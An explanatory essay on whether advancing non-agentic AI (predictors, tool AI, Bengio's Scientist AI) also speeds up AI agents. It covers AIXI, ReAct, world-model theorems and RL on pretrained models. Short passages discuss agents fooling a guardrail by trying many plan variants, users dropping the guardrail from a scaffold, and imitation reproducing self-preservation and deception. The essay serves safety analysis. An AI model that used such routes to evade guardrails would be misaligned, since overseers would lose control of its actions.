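# Does progress in non-agentic AI also speed up AI agents?

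## Predictors, tools and agents, and the proposal to advance one before the other

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. For example, a program that receives a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and edits again until they pass is an agent. Many other AI systems are not agents. A weather model predicts tomorrow's temperatures from today's measurements, and a route planner displays a route, but neither acts on its output. Researchers who worry that people could lose control of AI tend to worry most about agents, because a system that pursues goals may pursue the wrong ones. Some of them have proposed advancing AI that predicts and answers questions first, and developing agents later or not at all.

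The proposal depends on the assumption that non-agentic AI can advance while agents stay roughly where they were. This is far from obvious, because both run on the same chips, are trained on much of the same data, and today are often built from the same trained model. If most of the progress carries over, advancing the safer non-agentic systems also advances the more dangerous agents.

### What makes a system an agent

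Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, break agency into three properties, including intelligence and affordances. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including by reasoning. Affordances are the actions a system can take, and so the range of changes it can make in the world. On their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost wholly paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

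Goal-directedness is harder to define. Their test is whether a system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program does, since its moves favour winning over losing. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. If its developers train it only to give a high probability to the right label, it has no goal in this sense, because its outputs follow from the data. If the developers make cats count double, they add a preference that the data did not supply.

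Each property is a matter of degree, and so is agency. A weather model holds a lot of information about one narrow subject, but it has almost no affordances, since it only outputs numbers for people to read, and it has no preference about the weather. A chatbot has more of each property. It can discuss nearly anything, and its developers have trained it to give answers that people like, which is a goal of a sort. Its affordances are mainly the actions readers take based on its answers, plus web search if the developer has added it. A coding agent may contain the same model as the chatbot, but it also has a task to finish, permission to run commands and change files, and often extra training on finishing such tasks.

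A chatbot and a coding agent can be almost equally intelligent even if they differ considerably in affordances and goal-directedness. This gives a first reason to expect progress in non-agentic AI to carry over to agents, since research on non-agentic AI aims to raise intelligence, which agents also need. Bengio and colleagues think the danger requires all three properties together, and that removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control. Their design removes goal-directedness and minimizes affordances, but keeps intelligence because the system would be useless without it.

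Non-agentic AI includes both predictors and tool AI. A predictor is trained only to estimate what is true or what comes next, and is not rewarded for the effects of its answers. Tool AI gives people information or plans and leaves every action to them. A chatbot can be a tool without being a predictor, because "tool" describes how people use a system, not how developers trained it.

### How developers build a current system

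Work on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word). They then adjust its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, they minimise the average of

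−log p(next word | preceding words),

which is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Over an enormous body of text, this procedure rewards grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of them help in guessing how a sentence goes on. The result is a base model: a large model after pretraining and before any further training. It is a predictor in the strict sense. Give it a question and it may well continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are also text.

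Further training makes it useful. Developers usually show the model examples of instructions that people have carried out well, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward may come from people who rate answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Pretraining scores the model against text that already exists. RL scores it on how its own output turned out. Bengio and colleagues accordingly say that a language model trained only on the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and that instruction examples and RL from human feedback typically make it so.

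The last part is the scaffold, ordinary code that calls a model in a loop. The code sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the model's output specifies one of them, such as opening a file. The code opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. The loop runs until the output marks the task as finished. Even a base model can be used in such a loop. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the input describes a goal, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

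Pretraining produces a predictor, which further training can turn into an agent, so developers of either one pay for pretraining.

### The proposal from 2002 to 2025

The idea of steering technology by its order of arrival is older than language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, started from the weakness of bans. If a technology is feasible and lucrative, somebody will probably build it. No ban is watertight, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal to everyone. What people can affect is how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. Bostrom therefore recommended what he called differential technological development: slowing the arrival of dangerous technologies and hastening that of useful ones, above all any that make the dangerous ones less hazardous. In biotechnology this means promoting vaccines, sensors and antiviral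 drugs while delaying biological weapons. (Speeding up one kind of technology more than another, without holding anything back, goes by the name of differential acceleration.)

Bostrom added that developments which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless they happen in countries one trusts. That remark applies directly to AI, though he did not use it that way. He did not distinguish there between agentic and non-agentic AI, and he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, despite its dangers, because it would help against other threats.

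Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He was assessing a charity that hoped to make a future superintelligent agent safe by giving it the right goals, and he complained that it had overlooked tools. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user change the settings or ignore the advice. He wrote out the difference as two sets of instructions, both of which begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well.

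Karnofsky thought the tool far safer because misleading the user would not serve any of its instructions. People could also inspect its reasoning and test it before it had any effect on the world, and a sufficiently powerful tool might help them learn how to build a safe agent.

But the first instruction is the same in both sets, so improving the calculation for the tool also improves it for the agent. Karnofsky relied on the separation between calculating and executing to show that a tool was possible, but the same separation makes it easy to turn the tool into an agent by adding "execute A". A commenter in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* concluded that when the technology for a general-purpose tool arrives, the technology for a general-purpose agent will have arrived too, and that people will want agents no less than before.

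By 2023 the argument could refer to an existing system, OpenAI's language model GPT-4. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (Brandes, 2023) compared language models with systems that learn by open-ended RL. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) Brandes preferred language models partly because they work in text that people can read and monitor. He also thought that learning to predict human writing pushes a system less strongly towards superhuman ability than learning to win does. For example, a program that imitates human chess games ends up weaker than DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by RL and so was not limited to the human standard of play.

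His remaining reason concerned agency itself. Suppose model A gives satisfactory answers, while model B gives the same answers and can also plant text that lets a later run of itself carry out a plan no human would understand. Training on next-word prediction scores the two alike, so it does not favor B over A. This is a good argument about what prediction training rewards, but developers can add other training afterwards.

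Brandes favoured chaining calls to existing language models into larger systems, and gave as his example Auto-GPT, an early program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. He opposed training more capable models, especially on tasks that require planning ahead and reward long-term consequences. Because his objection was to certain kinds of training, an agent built from existing predictors without further training would be acceptable. But he expected such agents to work better once developers trained the underlying models for the purpose, and this worried him. A later commenter on his post thought he had been somewhat wrong about whether language models would be agentic, since people had deliberately built structure around them to make them so, but agreed that they could still be a safe foundation for non-agentic AI.

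A bolder proposal from the same year was to accelerate all of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. The reasoning was that deep learning is about the safest form of powerful AI anyone is likely to get, because people can interpret the networks, correct them and switch off the data centres they depend on. With enough computing power, somebody could instead simulate natural selection and produce an intelligence that nobody understands. Deep learning is ahead of this artificial evolution for now, and the proposal aims to widen its lead. Agents built on language models may lose some of deep learning's safety properties, but on this view the remaining ones are enough. The proposal excludes new types of general-purpose chips. Artificial evolution needs more computing power, so this exception amounts to a judgement about which kinds of progress would also help deep learning's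 rival.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors have since turned the preference into a research programme. They consider both of the main training methods hazardous, because RL can instil goals that nobody intended and imitating people can reproduce human motives, including self-preservation and deception. Nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to prevent this. Since the harm could extend to human extinction and its probability is unknown, they invoke the precautionary principle and propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable an answer is instead of choosing actions. They want it to speed up science, help build smarter AI safely, and act as a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. They concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and acting on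 the answers. To reduce this risk, they again propose guardrails, along with security measures and laws.

### Spillover and lead

Spillover is the part of an advance in non-agentic AI that also advances agents. The lead is the time between a non-agentic system reaching a given level of ability and an agent reaching it.

Suppose a county wants a new suburb to get used to buses before it fills with cars. Buses can start the day the road opens, and residents take about another year to buy cars, so buses have a one-year lead. If the county pays to open the road a year early, buses and cars both arrive a year sooner. The lead is still one year, and the suburb has a year less to prepare for traffic. If the county instead opens a bus lane a year early and keeps the main road on its old schedule, there is no spillover, because cars arrive no sooner, and the lead doubles to two years.

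The proposal to advance non-agentic AI first fails if the work speeds up agents at least as much. If a push brings both predictors and agents forward by ten months, people get no extra time to use good predictors before comparable agents exist, and they have ten fewer months to prepare for agents. If agents come forward by more than ten months, the predictors' lead shrinks. If agents come forward by less, the lead grows, but agents still arrive sooner than they otherwise would, so the added lead has to be worth more than the lost preparation time.

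How much this matters depends on what the non-agentic system is for. Karnofsky's tool can help design a safe agent only if the tool arrives before unsafe agents do. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so the non-agentic system must never fall behind. Their other hope depends less on timing. If people can get many of AI's benefits safely, governments may find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous systems.

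Progress in non-agentic AI can carry over to AI agents in several ways. Developers turn pretrained models into agents, so agents can benefit from better pretrained models and from gains in general ability. Predictive models can control robots, simulate training worlds or grade an agent's work. Agents can also benefit from the same chips, data centres, training techniques, data and know-how, and from lower running costs. Commercial incentives can also lead developers to turn a good tool into an agent.

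## How a predictor becomes an agent

Karnofsky's tool would become an agent if somebody added the instruction "execute A". A predictor needs slightly more, because it only estimates the effects of each action and does not choose among them. A short program can do the rest by requesting an estimate for each action and carrying out the best one. The rule is:

choose the action a that maximises P(goal reached | do(a), observations so far).

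The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(a) means carrying out action a, rather than observing that it happened. The outcomes to expect in these two cases can differ considerably. Engineers tend to restart a web server when the fault looks minor, so most websites recover soon after a restart, but restarting a server with a serious fault may not help. A predictor that has learned only the correlation will overestimate how much restarts help, and so will any agent built on it.

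Suppose a company's website is down and the goal is to restore it within the hour. A script queries the predictor for the probability that each of three actions will achieve this, carries out the one most likely to work, adds the result to the observations and repeats the process. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Estimate at the start | Estimate after the first attempt |
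|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Undo the latest software update | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Delete old log files | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The script first undoes the update. The site stays down, but the server now reports a full disk. Once that report is added to the observations, the predictor's estimates change, and the script deletes the old log files. The script and the predictor together are an agent, although the predictor only output six numbers. The goal is a line of text in the script, so anyone who can edit the script can change the goal.

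The estimates are harder to make on longer tasks. Reading an error log doesn't fix anything, but it may be the best action because it improves the next choice. To value it correctly, the predictor has to account for later actions. The script can have the predictor evaluate whole plans instead of single actions, or estimate the probability of success if the script keeps choosing well afterwards.

### AIXI, the ideal case

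In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described what this arrangement would look like with unlimited computing power. His theoretical agent, AIXI, combines a general method of prediction with an exhaustive search over actions. The method of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s to predict data by considering every computer program that could have produced it, and giving shorter programs more weight. In AIXI, the predictor gives each possible history the weight

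M = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ,

and at step k the agent chooses

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × M.

The letters in braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The terms are as follows:

- q is a program that might describe the agent's whole environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
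- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition keeps only the programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations o and rewards r in question. Those before step k have already happened, and the rest are one possible future.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last step, m.
- Each Σ in the choice of action averages over what the environment might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then pick its best action. The arg max returns the action to take now.

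After each action AIXI receives an observation, discards the programs that did not predict it, and repeats the calculation.

All of AIXI's information about its environment is in its predictor, M. The rest of the formula adds up rewards and searches over actions. With unlimited computing power, anyone who had the predictor could build the agent by adding only a reward and a search procedure, so progress in prediction would carry over completely to agents.

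No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. It still needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per action, and 2^l is more than 10^30 when l is just 100. AIXI shows that a good enough predictor gives an agent all the knowledge it needs, but not how much computation the search would take in practice.

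### The loop in language models

Converting a language model into an agent takes much less work. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, such as a note that it needs to find out who directed a film, then an action, such as a search for the film's title. The scaffold returns the result as an observation, and the model writes its next thought.

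Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two interactive tasks with a large model trained to predict text. They gave the model only one or two worked examples in the prompt and no further training. It beat systems trained for these tasks using imitation or RL by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site. Current agents still use much the same loop as ReAct, though developers now usually train the models for it with RL.

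In ReAct, the model writes whatever action would plausibly come next in a record of somebody solving the task. The loop does not apply the rule from the server example, which compares P(goal reached | do(a)) across actions, so the model generates one action instead of scoring thousands. But the quality of the actions depends on how well the model can predict competent behaviour, and it has little to base that prediction on when nobody has ever done the task well.

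A script can turn a predictor into an agent in two ways. If the predictor predicts the consequences of actions, the script can use it to compare possible actions. If it predicts what people do, the script can carry out the actions it predicts. A general-purpose predictor is likely to make both kinds of prediction.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to build a powerful predictor with no goals. It has two parts. The first is a world model. World models in general predict how a situation changes, including after a given action, and this one generates theories that explain the data. The second is an inference machine, a neural network that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

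The inference machine weights each theory in proportion to the probability the theory assigns to the observed data, multiplied by a prior that shrinks exponentially with the theory's length in bits, as Solomonoff's does with program length. It then averages the theories' predictions instead of relying on the best theory. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.7 and puts the chance that an action causes harm at 1%, while another has a weight of 0.3 and puts it at 60%. The average is about 19%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would estimate 1%.

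In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) added a formal argument that such a predictor is unlikely to develop goals of its own. To keep it from picking up human motives, they would relabel nearly all text in its training data as a record that a certain source made a certain claim. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would be stated as fact. The predictor then has to estimate whether each claim is true, as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Training rewards it only for matching the correct probabilities given a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its answers on the world.

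A perfectly trained predictor would report those probabilities, but an imperfect one might make errors that happen to serve some harmful end. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require a long series of errors that all understate the danger. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 of predictors would make all 10,000.

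That figure is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines, and the argument depends on C and R being small. The authors give reasons to expect this but cannot calculate either number. They accept that experiments could show that R is large but could not prove that it is small.

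Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the predictor has no goals of its own. The predictor can still be useful to someone who has goals, and the paper's guarantees don't cover whether it helps people build agents. The paper states that the predictor may form part of an agentic system, and that a scaffold together with a predictor can be an agent even if the predictor is not. The guarantees also exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds.

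Some of the features that make Scientist AI safe also make it easier to convert into an agent. To work as a guardrail, it has to estimate P(harm | do(a)) for each action a that an agent proposes. A user who replaces "harm" with "my goal is reached" and picks the action with the highest estimate is applying the conversion rule. The other route is to run the predictor in a loop like ReAct's, which could work if Scientist AI can reproduce an ordinary language model's predictions. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good Scientist AI could do this if a user asked, for each possible next word, how probable it is that the text continues with that word, but they have not tested it.

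Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that users could make this conversion, and that some might do so inadvertently. They proposed using a second copy of Scientist AI to reject questions or answers that look too dangerous. In the 2026 design, this guardrail is part of the scaffold, so somebody with their own copy of the predictor could write a scaffold without it.

Bengio also intends to make the conversion himself. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he could have presented the idea better, because he had emphasised predictors without goals while the world was demanding agents. After the guardrail, the next step in his programme is an agentic Scientist AI. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would use these estimates to derive a policy for choosing actions. Bengio thinks modified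 training can give this agent the same kind of guarantee. It would cover harm the AI causes of its own accord, but not harm people use it to cause. The paper that followed in July still listed safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work, so the guarantee for agents remains a research aim.

Some spillover to agents is therefore part of this project's plan. If the guarantee can be extended, the first agents to benefit might be safer than those they replace. But a user who wants a more dangerous agent can ask the same predictor about their own goal and leave out the safety goal.

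### Agents also contain predictors

A capable agent may need something like a predictor inside it. Some agents learn by trial and error which actions work, without learning an explicit model of their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, such an agent has still learned a world model, which others can recover from its choices.

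The result assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It can pursue goals of up to n sequential steps, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The result assumes nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

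In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a stuck door opens it with probability 0.7. The experimenter tells the agent to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens. An agent that presses the left button succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and one that presses the right button succeeds if it opens more than k times. When k is 6, pressing the right button succeeds with probability 0.65, so an optimal agent presses it. When k is 7, pressing the left button succeeds with probability 0.62, so the agent presses that one instead. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that a push opens the door about 70% of the time. Repeating this for other states and actions recovers the whole world model.

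For a true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, but that model can still be badly wrong about rare events. The result does not hold for agents whose goals depend only on the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of that kind need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities.

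Real environments are rarely fully visible, and many agents choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases and to agents with a narrower range of goals. Random choice makes the recovered model less accurate, and the proof for agents that choose this way requires δ to be below one half.

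These theorems suggest that agent developers cannot avoid the work of modeling an environment. If researchers building predictors have already done that work, agents may arrive sooner. However, an agent could also learn its model through its own trial and error, without non-agentic research. It also needs a model of only its own environment. An agent that runs a warehouse needs to predict how boxes and forklifts behave, so a better predictor of protein structures would not help it. The theorems also don't establish whether lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to building agents. If the main obstacle is search, or learning to act reliably, better predictors will speed up agent development less.

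Progress in agents could also help prediction, since anyone with a sufficiently general agent could extract a predictor of its environment from it. Some newer systems make predictors and agents even harder to separate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) counts some models that predict future observations and actions together as world models. A developer can use the predicted actions directly as a policy, with little further conversion.

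### Where the conversion breaks

The server example was easy because the script had only three actions to compare and the predictor's estimates were good. In most useful tasks, there are more actions to compare and the predictor's estimates are worse.

How much computation a search needs depends on what the predictor predicts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. A program with those rules can perfectly predict the board position after any move, but it cannot play well because there are too many possible games to search. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games. If a predictor could instead estimate the chance of winning after each move, a script would need only about 250 estimates to choose a move. Somebody would first have to train that predictor, and strong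 play requires large neural networks.

Some kinds of non-agentic AI are therefore likely to speed up agents more than others. A simulator that predicts one step at a time leaves the search to the agent's developer. Bengio and colleagues want their inference machine to answer questions about distant outcomes directly, so a finished Scientist AI would already have done much of the computation that search requires. The script would still need actions to ask about. It can list every move in Go, but not every email or computer program that an agent might write. For those, it needs another model, such as a language model, to suggest a few good candidates.

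Predictions are also less reliable for unfamiliar actions, because the past events a predictor learns from include few examples of them. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that with finite training, their predictor may be overconfident on rare questions. Their accuracy result covers the questions that users typically ask, but a script searching for the best action may send the predictor very different ones.

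A related error affects loops like ReAct's. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind pointed out in 2021 that a model trained to predict human behaviour may treat its own actions as evidence. If a model guesses a file name, the text now reads as though its writer knew the name, and the model may continue as if the guess were right. An error message can correct the mistake, but some actions produce none, and small errors can compound over a long task.

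Searching for the highest estimate makes these errors worse, because it favours actions that the predictor overrates. Suppose every action has a true success rate of 50%, and the predictor's estimates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With three actions, the highest estimate is about 58% on average. With a thousand, it is about 82%. The chosen action still succeeds half the time, so searching more actions adds false confidence without improving the result. If the predictor seriously misjudges some actions, the search may select a harmful one.

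The same problem affects guardrails. An agent that tries a thousand versions of a plan may find one that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude questions designed to fool the predictor from their argument.

Better calibration would help with both problems. If the predictor's estimates exactly matched the probabilities that the evidence supports, choosing the action with the highest estimate would not lead to disappointment on average. Scientist AI aims for this accuracy for safety reasons, but achieving it would also remove one of the main obstacles to using a predictor as an agent. For unfamiliar actions, the most direct remedy is to let the system act, record what happens and train on the results. A project that builds only predictors doesn't need to do this, so agent developers would still have to do it themselves.

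## Pretrained language models as the starting point for training agents

An agent trained by RL has to succeed at least once before there is anything to reward. Pretraining on text makes those first successes likely enough for RL to get started. If pretraining also determines how much RL can then improve the agent, much of the progress in text prediction carries over to agents.

### Why trial and error needs a good start

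If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and learns nothing until it succeeds, the average number of attempts up to the first reward is

p + 2(1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p.

When p is 1/1,000, the first reward takes about 1,000 attempts. If each attempt lasts a minute and they run one after another, the first reward takes about 17 hours. When p is 1/1,000,000,000, it takes about 1,900 years. Developers can shorten the wait by running many attempts at once, but they still have to pay for about a billion of them.

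A modest improvement in the starting model can make the difference between these two cases. In a 20-step task where a single wrong step ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 35% of the time will finish about once in 1.3 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish about once in 1,250. Doubling the accuracy of each step therefore cuts the average number of attempts needed to get the first reward by a factor of about a million. In real tasks, an agent can often notice a mistake and correct it, but the advantage of a better starting model still grows with the length of the task.

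Without pretraining, a language model has almost no chance of producing a particular answer. A network that picked word fragments at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given ten-fragment answer, on average, once in 10^50 attempts.

RL can work from scratch when rewards come easily. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and learned Go by playing against itself, so one side won every game, however badly both played. A model learning to fix bugs or book trips may fail every attempt and earn no reward. Developers can make early rewards more common by starting with easier tasks or rewarding partial progress, but the model still has to do something right occasionally.

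### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without first training it on the worked examples that usually come before RL. The model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The base model received questions in mathematics, programming and logic, inside a template with instructions to reason before answering. A program checked each answer by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for using the right format, regardless of how it had reasoned.

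For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and the training compared them with one another. Each attempt received a score of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If 8 of the 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, each correct one scores 1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it scores 3.9 and the others −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the average and score 0, so training on that question does not make a correct answer more likely.

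The full run had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. On problems the starting model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a run of that size would produce thousands of successes to learn from. On problems it solves once in a billion attempts, the chance of getting at least one success in the run would be about 1 in 190, unless practice on easier problems helped.

DeepSeek-V3-Base was good enough for the method to work. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest with whole-number answers. The share of correct answers rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The first version of the paper gave a final score of 71.0%, which also appears in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative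 AI* (2025).

The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and more of the text went back over earlier steps. DeepSeek had not supplied examples of this behavior. But it allowed longer answers late in the run, and the score jumped when it did.

The same recipe failed on weaker starting models. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful gain on AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially.

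Size is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. The version of that model trained to follow instructions scored 7.9%. This model also has 7 billion parameters, so its mathematical pretraining probably made the difference. DeepSeek chose it partly because it came out in August 2024, before OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, so its training text could not have included that model's outputs. A later base model might simply have imitated them.

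*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, collected scores for several models trained with RL directly from a base model. RL on Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while RL on MiMo-7B-Base, a model less than a quarter of the size, reached 56.4%. Two groups that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3% and 36.7%, so the details of the RL also matter. But the choice of starting model explains more of the spread in these results than the difference between those two groups' RL recipes does.

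R1-Zero is barely an agent, because it can only write text, but developers train agents in much the same way. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025), a survey of how people build agents, summarises the current method as a language model plus RL plus a task environment. The environment might be a web browser or a folder of code instead of a mathematics problem.

### What the base model has to supply

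A base model can score about as well as another and still be a poorer starting point for further training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) applied identical RL to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, base models with about 3 billion parameters each. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

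Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues examined four habits that might explain the gap: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning (RL) began, all four were much more common in Qwen's outputs. RL can only strengthen behavior that appears in successful attempts, so it had less to strengthen in Llama.

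To test this explanation, the researchers trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that showed the habits, then repeated the RL. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did so even when every worked example ended in a wrong answer, so Llama had not simply learned correct solutions. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler did not help, which rules out length as the cause.

Those worked examples all concerned Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues tried a more general intervention. They continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages that they had selected and rewritten to bring out the habits. This was enough for Llama to improve under RL as Qwen had. It is direct evidence of spillover, because the researchers changed only what the model learned to predict, and the later RL achieved more.

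In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale. They began with the same two base models and also found that Llama responded badly to RL on mathematics. It gave an answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Before RL, they trained Llama further on next-word prediction, a stage many developers call mid-training.

The choice of text mattered a great deal. In trials with 20 billion tokens (word fragments), training on one collection of mathematical web pages greatly improved Llama's performance after RL, while training on another barely improved it. In the full version, Llama trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion more that included worked solutions. This raised its average score on four mathematics tests before RL from 10.6% to between 23.5% and 27.3%, depending on the kind of solutions.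 After RL, the version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

Wang and colleagues also ran RL on three checkpoints from a separate mid-training run, taken after 20 billion, 70 billion and 100 billion tokens. The 70-billion and 100-billion-token checkpoints scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it. Tests of a non-agentic system can therefore understate how useful it will be for training an agent.

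These experiments are limited evidence because they used small models on mathematics and number puzzles, where a program can check the answer. The extra text was also not typical of what somebody would choose for a system meant only to predict. Gandhi and colleagues selected theirs for habits that help RL, and some of the worked solutions in OctoThinker came from models already trained with RL. The results show that pretraining can make RL much more effective, but ordinary improvements in prediction might help less than improvements aimed at helping RL.

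Agent developers also train models to predict agents' behaviour. According to Sang and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot generated large numbers of records of tool use to train its K2 model, which also went through several stages of RL. They also report that the developers of UI-TARS, an agent that operates graphical interfaces, trained it on recorded examples to predict the next click or keystroke. Developers who wanted to improve predictors while doing little for agents could leave such records out, but the resulting predictor would be worse at predicting how agents behave.

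### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about what RL does to a good starting model. It might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If RL mostly improves reliability, the base model limits how capable an agent can become, and progress in agents depends heavily on progress in prediction. If RL teaches the model to solve new problems, developers could keep improving agents from the same base model even if non-agentic research stopped.

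*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the reported score is the average over all problems. With k = 1 this measures how reliable the model is. With a large k it measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

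Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts. After RL, it solves six of them on 90% of attempts but never solves the other four. RL has raised its average success rate from 10% to 54% while reducing the number of problems it can solve from ten to six.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | nearly 100% |
| After RL | 54% | 60% |

The RL-trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems than its base model. The paper found that RL-trained models solved more problems when the models had few attempts at each one, while their base models solved more when they had many. This held across several families of models and in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models' solutions were also ones that the base models might plausibly have written. The paper concluded that the RL methods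 it tested bring out reasoning ability already in the base model.

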